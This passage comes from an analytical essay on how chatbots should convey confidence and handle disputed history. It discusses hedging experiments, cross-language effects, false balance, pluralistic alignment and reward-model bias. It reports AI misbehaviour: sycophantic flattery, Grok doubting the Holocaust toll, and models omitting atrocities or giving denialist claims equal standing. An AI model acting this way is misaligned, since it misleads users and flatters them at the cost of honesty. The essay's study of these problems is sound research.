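The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. Yet one of the least common ways respondents checked an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. Most people who want this information will therefore get it only if the chatbot provides it without being asked.

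Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the rest. In most versions, the screenshot also signalled high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

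The signals had little effect. On a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones 3.62, which is still above the midpoint. Average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount. Percentages didn't change the ratings significantly more than words did, although 85% and 30% are far apart. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

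People's preferences did not predict these effects well. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any indicator. A percentage below 100% may remind people that the system can be wrong, and lower trust is an improvement if they trusted it too much before.

### How much difference the wording makes

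An older experiment found much stronger effects. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now out of date, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers could compare these estimates with how often the answers were right, which comes close to measuring success as the listener view defines it.

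People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly picked right answer higher than a randomly picked wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence ranked such pairs correctly about 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

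Steyvers and colleagues next had the models begin their explanations with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up raised people's estimates of the models' accuracy. The researchers then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these answers, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using ratings already collected, so nobody used a system that chose its wording this way. Still, it suggests that readers can make use of hedges that reflect the model's confidence.

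The two experiments may have had different results because each participant in the older one judged 40 answers and could notice that some sounded surer than others, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one. Warren and colleagues suspect that showing only one answer weakened the effect of their indicators. They also tried putting the doubt in the sentence instead of a label, so its placement doesn't explain the difference. If hedges work mainly by contrast, a regular user who has seen a chatbot answer some questions without hedging will learn more from its "I'm not sure" than a newcomer will.

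In 2024, Kim and colleagues studied openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." According to Warren and colleagues' summary of that work, such phrases change how much people rely on and trust an answer, and small differences in wording produce quite different reactions.

Better impressions of a model's accuracy don't always lead to better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues also had participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When participants rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. By contrast, Fregosi, Campagner and Cabitza (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved their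 decisions. A person who doubts the answer to a puzzle can work it out again, but someone who doubts a claim about 1483 probably needs a source as well as a warning.

### Length, fluency and a friendly manner

An answer's length, as well as its hedges, affects how sure it sounds. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations, from a bare statement of about nine words to as many as 115. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. "I am somewhat sure" therefore conveys more confidence when a long paragraph follows it than when it stands alone. A developer who compiles a table of how readers understand each hedge would have to account for the length of the answer too.

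Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rate an eloquent system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers (*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*). Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar report in McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to check the information made them more sceptical.

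Wineburg and Ziv (2025) explain in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* that historians look first at who wrote a document, when, and how the author was connected to the events. Many students skip this and read the document as they would a textbook. In a pilot study, Wineburg and Ziv's research group asked students to judge a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student praised it for touching on everything a person could think to ask, and another wrote that it "gave a detailed response".

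Wineburg and Ziv call the chatbot's confident tone "a likely culprit". They may be right, but both students praised the answer's coverage, and neither mentioned its tone. The students' comments fit the finding about length at least as well. A better test would give two groups of pupils the same account of the princes' disappearance, with hedges for only one group, and ask each pupil how likely it is that Richard was guilty.

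### The same reader in two languages

Languages differ in how often their speakers hedge. Japanese speakers routinely add phrases like "I think" or "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use more emphatic wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all now old, follow these habits. They told the models to answer exam questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing confidence in each answer. GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong ones in 42% of its English and 80% of its Mandarin answers.

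The researchers then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because the same people did the task in both languages, differences in how cautious or trusting people are can't explain the results.

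Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that these readers discount hedges in Japanese, which would cancel out the extra caution in the models' wording. This makes sense, because readers learn little about a claim from a phrase that people add to almost everything. But the participants also relied more on strongly worded replies in Japanese (79% of the time, against an average of 66% for English across the three groups). Discounting hedges can't explain that, so perhaps they were readier to trust the Japanese replies whatever the wording.

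Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying how often people rely on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o in Japanese, this gives

$$0.789 \times 0.1485 \approx 0.117$$

or about 12%, compared with 7.5% in English. The estimate is rough, because people's reliance comes from geography questions and the error rate from exam questions. It also covers only strongly worded answers, so it doesn't show how often readers of each language would be misled overall.

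Even so, the experiment is some of the best evidence for the listener view. A developer who tunes a model's hedges on English readers and then translates them word for word will probably convey a different level of confidence in Japanese. The experiment also suggests that a system can adapt to the language of a conversation without guessing much about the person, since the same person responded differently in each language.

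### When any answer is enough

Some readers may pay little attention to wording because they expect the model to know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult a language model. The researchers chose a model and questions that it almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't be a sensible use of a reliable tool.

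In one experiment, people who could consult the model declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for people without it. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with access abandoned some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, access raised people's average confidence in their answers from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on declining was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

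Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With the model available, these participants got 16% of the questions right, got about 76% wrong and declined 8%, losing about 6 cents per question. Without it, they got 27% right, declined 41% and lost about half a cent per question.

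These figures don't measure the harm that current chatbots do. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but often answered the others correctly. The researchers also didn't vary how sure the advice sounded, so it's unknown whether "I'm not sure, but perhaps green" would have led more people to say they didn't know. The study does show that people can become much surer of an answer because a machine has supplied one, so a developer who wants to prevent this can't rely on readers to doubt the answer themselves.

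### Being understood and being believed

The listener view raises an awkward question about whether a model should state a confidence it doesn't have. Suppose a model puts a claim at 65% and says so, and the reader understands this but trusts chatbots too much and ends up 85% sure. If success means that the reader's final belief matches the evidence, the model should have said about 45%, so that the reader would end up at 65%. For a reader who distrusts chatbots and always subtracts 20 points, it should have said 85%.

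Both replies would be lies about the probability the model assigns to the claim. They would also stop working once people found out, because readers who knew the system inflated its figures for sceptics would become even more sceptical. And some distrust is reasonable. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, whichever indicator they saw. To cancel this out, a system would have to sound surer about a drug dose than about watering a houseplant, even if both answers were equally likely to be right.

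A narrower version of the view avoids this. Under this version, readers only need to understand correctly the probability the system assigns to the claim, and they decide how far to believe it. A specialist on the fifteenth century who reads "65%" may have good reasons to remain 90% confident. This version still justifies replacing "probably" with "more likely than not" in the earlier example, because that change corrects a misunderstanding, but it doesn't justify changing the number to make up for a reader's trust or distrust.

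Most of the experiments with chatbots measured whether people believed a reply, not how they understood its hedges. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be right, Warren and colleagues asked about accuracy and trust, and Rathi and colleagues counted how often people relied on a reply. The Japanese result could therefore come from a misunderstanding of the hedge, which better wording could fix, or from greater trust in the reply, which developers should not try to change through wording. Surveys about the IPCC's terms measured understanding by asking readers what probability the writers had in mind. A developer would need similar surveys of chatbot users, in each language, before adapting its wording to those users.

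### Telling people what they want to hear

Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Critics of the listener view can argue that it would make sycophancy a policy. If confidence should fit the reader's expectations, each user would get an answer they would probably find well judged. Someone who demands to know who killed the Princes in the Tower would hear "Richard III" with no caveats, and a loyal defender of Richard would hear "nobody knows". A Brazilian who learned at school that Santos-Dumont made the first flight would hear that he did, and someone who doubts that six million Jews died in the Holocaust would get a hesitant answer.

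Companies have a motive to fit a chatbot's confidence to each user. Aalborg University describes an experiment in which 24 people used a chatbot that varied how sure it sounded. Participants found confident answers more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But one participant lost trust "immediately" when the chatbot was too assertive, and another thought "I'm not sure" sounded honest. A company that catered to each of these people's tastes would make its chatbot sound sure to some users and doubtful to others about the same fact.

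Sounding too sure lowers users' trust only when they discover a mistake. When Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer had been right, average trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence signals and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. The mistakes themselves had a much larger effect, lowering trust by 1.42 points on average across both kinds of signal. In ordinary use, many people never learn that a historical claim was wrong, so a company that measures satisfaction straight after the answer will miss most of this loss of trust.

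Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may be preferable because people lose so much trust after confident mistakes. Caution would reduce that loss, but it is also a way of managing trust. A system that reports 55% confidence when its record supports 65% misinforms the reader, even if the reader forgives its mistakes more easily.

Defenders of the listener view have a good reply to the charge of sycophancy. They can let a model adapt its wording to the reader while requiring it to convey the same probability to everyone. The impatient user can have the short answer "Probably Richard III", as long as that user understands "probably" correctly. Richard's defender gets the same probability, perhaps with more of the evidence in Richard's favor. The person who doubts the Holocaust figure gets "about six million" without a hedge, and perhaps a longer account of how historians calculated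 it. The Brazilian may need an explanation of what different people count as a flight, but the facts about 1903 and 1906 stay the same. Whether models do give the same account of a dispute in different languages is a separate question.

A developer could test this rule in two ways. The first is to write pairs of requests from users who share a language and age but want opposite answers, and check that the replies express the same confidence. The second is to take two groups of readers who understand hedges differently, give each group the wording meant for it, and ask what probability the system assigned. Both groups should name about the same figure, even if the wording differs.

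### Whether the two can be kept apart

None of these experiments tested a system that adapts its wording to different readers while keeping the probability fixed. The closest studies each addressed part of this task. Steyvers and colleagues showed that wording tied to a model's internal confidence brings readers' estimates closer to its accuracy. Yeh and colleagues built a system that calculates a corrected probability, then looks up a hedge to express it. Both used the same wording rules for every reader.

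The results without such a separation are discouraging. Praise or criticism can change a model's stated confidence, and pressure to change an answer can make its calibration much worse, as Zhang and colleagues found. When users asked for a distorted account of contested events, the models that Ortu and colleagues tested departed from the scholarly account in most replies. Some of those requests were explicit instructions, so following them isn't quite the same as being swayed. But when a model receives the question and the user's wishes together, and has to produce a probability and a tone in one reply, the wishes can clearly affect the probability.

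A developer could split the work between two programs. The first would remove the user's identity and opinions from the question and estimate the probability. The second would choose the wording from a table of how readers of the user's language understand each phrase, without information about which answer the user prefers. Removing opinions would be difficult because people build them into their questions. Someone who asks "Why did Henry VII have the princes killed?" is assuming that he did. The program would have to change the question to "Who, if anyone, had the princes killed?", and that rewriting could introduce mistakes.

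Failures are also harder to notice when the system adapts more finely. If it uses one table of confidence phrases for all Japanese conversations, outsiders can ask Japanese readers what they understood and compare the results with English. If it infers a private setting for each user from past chats, every user may see different wording, and each sees only their own. Adapting to a user's nationality or political opinions would be especially dangerous, because these can predict which answer the user wants as well as how they read a hedge.

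The evidence therefore supports adapting to the language of the conversation, and possibly to age in a product for schools, much more strongly than adapting to individuals. Printing the probability beside the words would help people check whether the system had changed more than its wording. For example, two people with opposite loyalties could compare their answers and see that one got "probably (about 65%)" and the other "possibly (about 40%)".

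## The view that a system should describe a dispute and give no verdict

A language model could also give Richard III's admirers and his accusers the same answer by leaving out the probability. If someone asked who killed the Princes in the Tower, it would explain why Michael Hicks thinks the boys were killed and why Philippa Langley thinks they survived, without saying which account is more likely. People who hold the no-verdict view want a model to answer this way whenever people seriously disagree.

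Describing a dispute without giving a verdict avoids the calibration view's problem with open questions. Nobody can check an 80% chance that Richard was guilty, but readers can confirm from Langley's writing that she believes the boys survived. This approach also shows respect for people who disagree by presenting their reasons and leaving the choice to the reader.

Another argument is that a popular chatbot gives its verdict to a very large number of people, whereas a historian who blames Richard is one of many, and her readers can pick up another book. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. Using it changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers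 to a survey afterwards. The experiment shows that a one-sided assistant can influence users, but it didn't test whether ordinary chatbots do. Switching to another chatbot might not provide a second opinion, since Röttger and colleagues found that models from different companies lean the same way on political topics, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026).

### The range of reasonable answers

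Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined the idea more precisely in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer "correct" if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. When a question has no established correct answer, an "Overton-pluralistic" model presents the whole window instead of picking one answer.

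An answer can therefore count as reasonable because evidence supports it or because many people believe it. If enough people came to believe that the Nazis killed far fewer than six million Jews, that claim would qualify through popularity alone. Sorensen and colleagues designed the scheme for questions without an established correct answer, and they let developers add further restrictions, for safety for example. Either measure could exclude the claim, but somebody would have to decide that it doesn't belong before the model starts describing views.

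Researchers who measure whether a model presents the right range run into the same difficulty. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two scores. If $H$ is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and $M$ is the set of views in the model's answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose researchers accept three accounts of the princes: Richard had them killed, somebody else did, or they survived. An answer that gives only the first two has coverage of 2/3 and validity of 1. An answer that gives all three, plus the claim that the boys never existed, has coverage of 1 but validity of 3/4. Without the validity score, a model could do better by listing more views, however absurd.

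Both scores depend on who drew up $H$, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) similarly asks for whom an answer has to be reasonable. Producing the range is easier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it, whereas an earlier system needed several models and another to merge their answers.

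### Answers that both sides approve of

Evidence that people accept such answers comes from American politics. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer by how people on opposite sides rate it. They first exclude any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing it from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one that both sides approve of equally.

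To test this, they took 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, and found 10 Reddit posts on each, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered every post in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was as follows:

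| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's usual answers were even-handed in that both sides liked them equally, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. Compared with an answer that took their own side, a balanced answer that included the other side's case lowered people's approval by less than 10% on average. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and one participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

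Presenting more views doesn't necessarily make an answer seem more neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between how many legitimate viewpoints a model covers and its political neutrality. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's view can alienate another, and that long answers are harder to read.

It is unclear how far this applies to history. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect equal approval to favour accuracy on factual questions too, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they haven't tested this. If one group says that soldiers killed 5,000 villagers and another says that nobody died, both might accept "the number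 of deaths is disputed" more readily than the true figure.

Stray and colleagues' suggestion for choosing which sides to include has a similar weakness. If an answer has room for ten positions, any tenth of the population that shares a view would be entitled to one of them. They acknowledge that this represents people rather than ideas. Like Larry Sanger's proposal for Wikipedia, the method suits questions of value, such as school vouchers, better than questions of fact.

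### False balance

The main objection to the no-verdict view is that it can produce false balance, presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the campaigner Rupert Read and a climate change denier to debate the question "Is climate change real?" Read refused. His objection makes sense even if the presenter treats both guests fairly and reports their views accurately, because listeners who know little about the subject can reasonably but wrongly conclude from a debate on a respected station that scientists are split.

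*When fairness is flawed*, by Megan Imundo and Rapp, reports three experiments in which people who read arguments against climate change thought that experts agreed less, even if they also read the consensus view. The expertise of the person making the arguments made no difference.

Repeating a false claim may also make it more believable. *‘Fuel to the fire’*, from the Australian National University, describes a study in which claims from climate sceptics seemed truer to people the second time. More than 90% of the participants endorsed climate science, and the effect occurred even when they could tell that a claim supported the other side. A chatbot that gives a denier's case in full for the sake of fairness therefore does some harm even to readers who reject that case.

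One remedy is to give the better-supported side more room, as Wikipedia's due-weight rule does. But Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, found no evidence that a similar remedy works in televised discussions. In three experiments, 887 people watched a mock discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. The deniers did about as much damage to viewers' attitudes when they were outnumbered, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. A chatbot that spends five paragraphs on the historians and one on the denier may also fail to reduce the denier's influence if it doesn't explain the difference in space.

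The no-verdict policy is therefore safe only after someone has decided which questions are settled, and that decision is itself a verdict. Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with enough believers to cause a recognizable controversy is no longer fringe, and that suppressing it is probably a mistake. They are right that a chatbot sometimes has to describe a false belief, for instance when a pupil asks what Holocaust deniers claim. But it can say that the belief is false without suppressing it.

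### The three cases under a no-verdict policy

The policy can go badly wrong on a question like the death toll of the Holocaust. A model that treated the toll as a dispute would report that historians put it at about six million and that other people consider this an exaggeration. Although both statements are true, together they misleadingly suggest that the figure is open to serious doubt. The only way to avoid this is to exempt the question from the policy, which means relying on a judgment that historians have already made. Developers can't assume that a model will accept that judgment, since Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly expressed scepticism about the figure in 2025.

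The princes suit the policy much better, because the evidence really is inconclusive. Even so, a list isn't free of probabilities. Suppose a model names Richard, the four other suspects from the Historic Royal Palaces page and the possibility that the boys survived, all in the same neutral tone. A reader who knows nothing else might treat the six accounts as equally likely and give Richard a one-in-six chance. If the evidence supports 80%, the list adds

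$$\left(\tfrac{1}{6} - 0.8\right)^2 \approx 0.40$$

to the reader's expected squared penalty, ten times as much as the misread "probably" in the earlier example about wording. Few readers would divide the chances quite so evenly. But most historians suspect Richard, and a list that leaves this out withholds the most useful thing that a non-specialist could learn from it.

The policy is nearly right for the dispute over the first aeroplane flight. A model can describe the flights of 1903 and 1906 and explain that people disagree about which should count as the first, a disagreement that no archive could settle. But whether a slope helped the Wrights take off at Kitty Hawk is a question of fact, so the model should report how good the evidence for that claim is. A model may therefore need to give a verdict on only part of a question.

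### How models answer questions about disputed history

Ortu and colleagues compiled HistoricalMisinfo, a set of contested events that shows how and how often language models depart from the scholarly account. They turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a social media post. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each reply was closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. With neutral requests, Grok-3-mini failed least often (10.6%) and Mistral-7B most often (31.6%). When asked for the denialist or otherwise distorted version, all five models failed more than 80% of the time.

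After neutral requests, very few of the failed replies stated the distorted version as fact. Most either gave both versions equal standing or left out the worst of what happened, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". In GPT-4.1-mini's failures, omission accounted for 54.5% of the judges' scores and false balance for 28.5%. In Grok-3-mini's, false balance accounted for 44.7%, but the model failed only about one time in ten, so roughly 5% of all its replies to neutral requests were falsely balanced. Omission is harder for a reader to notice, because a falsely balanced answer shows that another account exists.

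Failure rates also varied with the format requested. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debates and speeches, and among the lowest for fact checks and textbook chapters. A 280-character post has little room for two accounts and the reasons behind them, so a no-verdict policy is hard to follow in the formats where people most want a short answer.

These figures need some caution. No historians helped to compile the accounts, and none of the five models is among the strongest of 2026. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, and Iran's failure rate of 53%, the highest of any country, is based on a single event. People checked only 30 replies, and the judges' majority matched theirs 86% of the time. The high failure rates for distorted versions also partly measure obedience to requests that may be legitimate. For example, a teacher might ask for a patriotic account of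 a war to show pupils what propaganda looks like.

Ortu and colleagues' scoring also in effect sets a target for how confident a model should sound, close to flat assertion, for all 500 events. When a user asks for opposing viewpoints and the model supplies them without saying which is correct, the judges' instructions class the reply as false balance, and the same scale counts mild hedging as an imperfection. That target suits the Holocaust, but the events also include China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, where the distorted version includes the Chinese government's description of the war as a "self-defensive counterattack". China certainly sent troops across the border, but whether an attack counts as self-defence is at least partly a matter of interpretation.

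Models may resist false balance better when a user merely sounds doubtful. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) collected 135,000 replies about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, varying how sceptical the user seemed. Scores for false balance stayed close to zero throughout. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker under the same pressure, and it stated basic climate facts less firmly over five rounds of growing scepticism.

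Scientific bodies have often published the consensus on these subjects, which probably helps the models. Documentation seems to matter for historical events too. In HistoricalMisinfo, the failure rate was 11% for the 75 events from Germany and 38% for the 50 from Guinea.

### The same dispute in different languages

A model that describes a dispute without ranking the accounts still has to choose which ones to mention. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, tested whether that choice depends on the language of the question. They asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and analysed 75,896 answers. The models included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3.

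Without being told to, the models mostly described the dispute. They presented the credit as fully contested in 60.5% of answers. In another 34.9%, they named a main inventor along with at least one rival, or noted that credit varies. Only 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact, a category that included hedged answers such as "probably the Wright brothers" because they didn't name anyone else with a claim. This single-name share was 10% for the aeroplane.

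The language of the question affected who appeared in the answer. Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, and the models named him in 85% of answers in Russian but only 48% of answers in other languages. They named Santos-Dumont in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers whatever the language. Longer answers don't explain the difference, because answers in an inventor's associated language were slightly shorter on average. English speakers are less likely than Portuguese speakers to learn that Santos-Dumont has a claim, though naming an inventor isn't the same as crediting him.

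Users who already know about a rival inventor are also more likely to be told about one. Only one name was given as settled fact in 3.1% of answers when the question named two inventors, compared with 11.2% when it just asked who invented something.

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) made 13 models give verdicts on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The models first had to reply "Yes" or "No", and the instructions ruled out "It depends". Over four identical runs, models gave the same reply every time in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. They often contradicted their yes or no when they rated the same statement from 1 to 10.

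The statements differ in kind. One is that the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania, and the replies in all four languages agreed almost perfectly. Another is that the population, language and culture of Dacia survived the Roman withdrawal. Historians still debate this, and the replies in Russian matched the overall majority only 31% of the time. Whether the Treaty of Trianon was an injustice to Hungarians is largely a question of values, so a forced "Yes" or "No" reveals little about the model's knowledge. But the replies in Hungarian also departed from the majority on whether Transylvania was mostly Romanian in 1918, which is a question about population figures. A no-verdict policy wouldn't fix that, because the model would still need to get the figures right.

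Whether a chatbot passes judgment can vary with the language. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of older chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, reports that Google's Bard added moral statements to more than 80% of its English answers about specific atrocities against Poles. It did so about a quarter as often in Russian.

Neither the invention study nor the Romanian one shows whether any answer admitted that it depended on the language of the question. Guey and colleagues write that users get no signal of this. But they recorded only whether an answer acknowledged the dispute, whom it named, what language it was in and whether it was a refusal, so they would have missed an admission. They have put the raw answers online, so someone could search for one. Cocu and colleagues limited some replies to a single word or number, which left no room for an admission. The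 models also wrote essays, but another model rated only how far each essay agreed with the statement.

A model answering in English has no record of what it would have written in Portuguese, so it could honestly give only a general warning that its answers may differ by language. Readers would benefit more from seeing the same list of claimants to the first airplane flight in every language, with a note that Brazilians usually credit Santos-Dumont and Americans the Wrights. Developers can test whether the lists match by comparing translations of the answers.

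### Saying how the evidence lies

The best reply to the no-verdict view is that a system can describe a dispute fully and still say which side the evidence supports. Sorensen and colleagues themselves suggest remedying false balance by having a model state the support or certainty for each answer along with the answer itself. Stray and colleagues also concede that an AI system that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds.

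Experiments suggest that the remedy works. When Imundo and Rapp's participants read a statement about the weight of the evidence after the contrarian arguments, the arguments no longer lowered their estimate of how much experts agree, and some of their beliefs moved towards the consensus. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up", Rapp told Northwestern University (2022). Schmid and colleagues found that a short explanation of false balance, shown before the discussion, protected viewers, which outnumbering the deniers had not done. Their participants were mostly university students, and both teams studied questions on which scientists overwhelmingly agree. Nobody seems to have tested a sentence like "most historians suspect Richard III, but without hard evidence", which has to convey a leaning without implying a consensus.

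If a model adds a sentence saying which side the evidence favours, the no-verdict view no longer avoids the need for a probability. The developer again has to decide how strongly the evidence points towards Richard, from the model's record on similar questions or from what historians say. The added sentence also brings back the worry about one model's judgment reaching very many people. Naming the historians and giving their reasons reduces that worry, because it gives readers a basis for rejecting the model's judgment. A bare "80%" gives them none, so the no-verdict view is still right that, on open questions, a model should present the rival accounts and the grounds for each.

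There is no good reason to refuse a verdict on a settled question. If a user asks what Holocaust deniers say, a model can explain it, as long as it also explains why they are wrong. Refusing is most defensible when people agree on the facts but differ over values or definitions. For example, no evidence could show that a "first flight" has to include an unaided take-off, so a model that declines to choose between the Wright brothers and Santos-Dumont isn't withholding anything it could know.

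## Who sets the level now: companies, deployers and users

When a chatbot replies that Richard III "probably" had the Princes in the Tower killed, people's earlier choices made that word likely, though nobody picked it for that question. Raters compared answers during training, researchers designed the tests that companies compete on, employees wrote the company's rules, a deployer added standing instructions, and the user phrased the question. Most of them affected how sure the answer sounds without meaning to.

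### Raters and reward models

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from training on preferences. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much raters would probably like them, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

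$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose two answers about the princes differ only in the word "probably", and raters pick the one without it 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the answer without "probably" higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Raters would hardly notice this preference in their own choices, but training applies it to every answer.

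Mistakes favour hedging instead, if raters notice them. Suppose a fifth of the answers are wrong, and a flat error scores 3 points lower than a hedged one whenever a rater spots it. If raters spot every error, leaving out the hedges gains 0.41 points but loses 0.6, so hedged answers score higher. If they spot only half, the loss falls to 0.3 and flat answers score higher. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the pressure towards flat assertion is strongest where raters can't tell who is right, as with the princes.

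Three 2024 papers found this lean in human raters and reward models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined human preference data that developers use for training and found that raters were biased against answers expressing uncertainty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive the answers were, and raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer.

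The problem remains when language models replace the raters. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested language models, including GPT-4o, as graders of other models' answers and found that they marked answers down for hedging.

Rater bias doesn't make every finished model overconfident, though. Developers can reward calibration directly, as Damani and colleagues did, and nearly all the models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on easy questions. The evidence shows a pressure toward overconfidence that developers have to counteract, but not how well any particular company has done so.

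Raters know they are choosing the better answer, but unless their instructions mention confidence, they have no reason to think they are also choosing how sure a chatbot will sound to other people. The same is true of users who click a thumbs-up button. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and later explained that it had added a reward based on these clicks. The company concluded that such behavioural problems should be "launch blocking" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

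Researchers who write benchmarks mostly want to measure what a model knows, but by giving no credit for "I don't know" they also reward guessing.

### How sure OpenAI tells its models to sound

The people who write a company's rules do choose a level of confidence knowingly. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Lawyers and communications staff contribute along with researchers.

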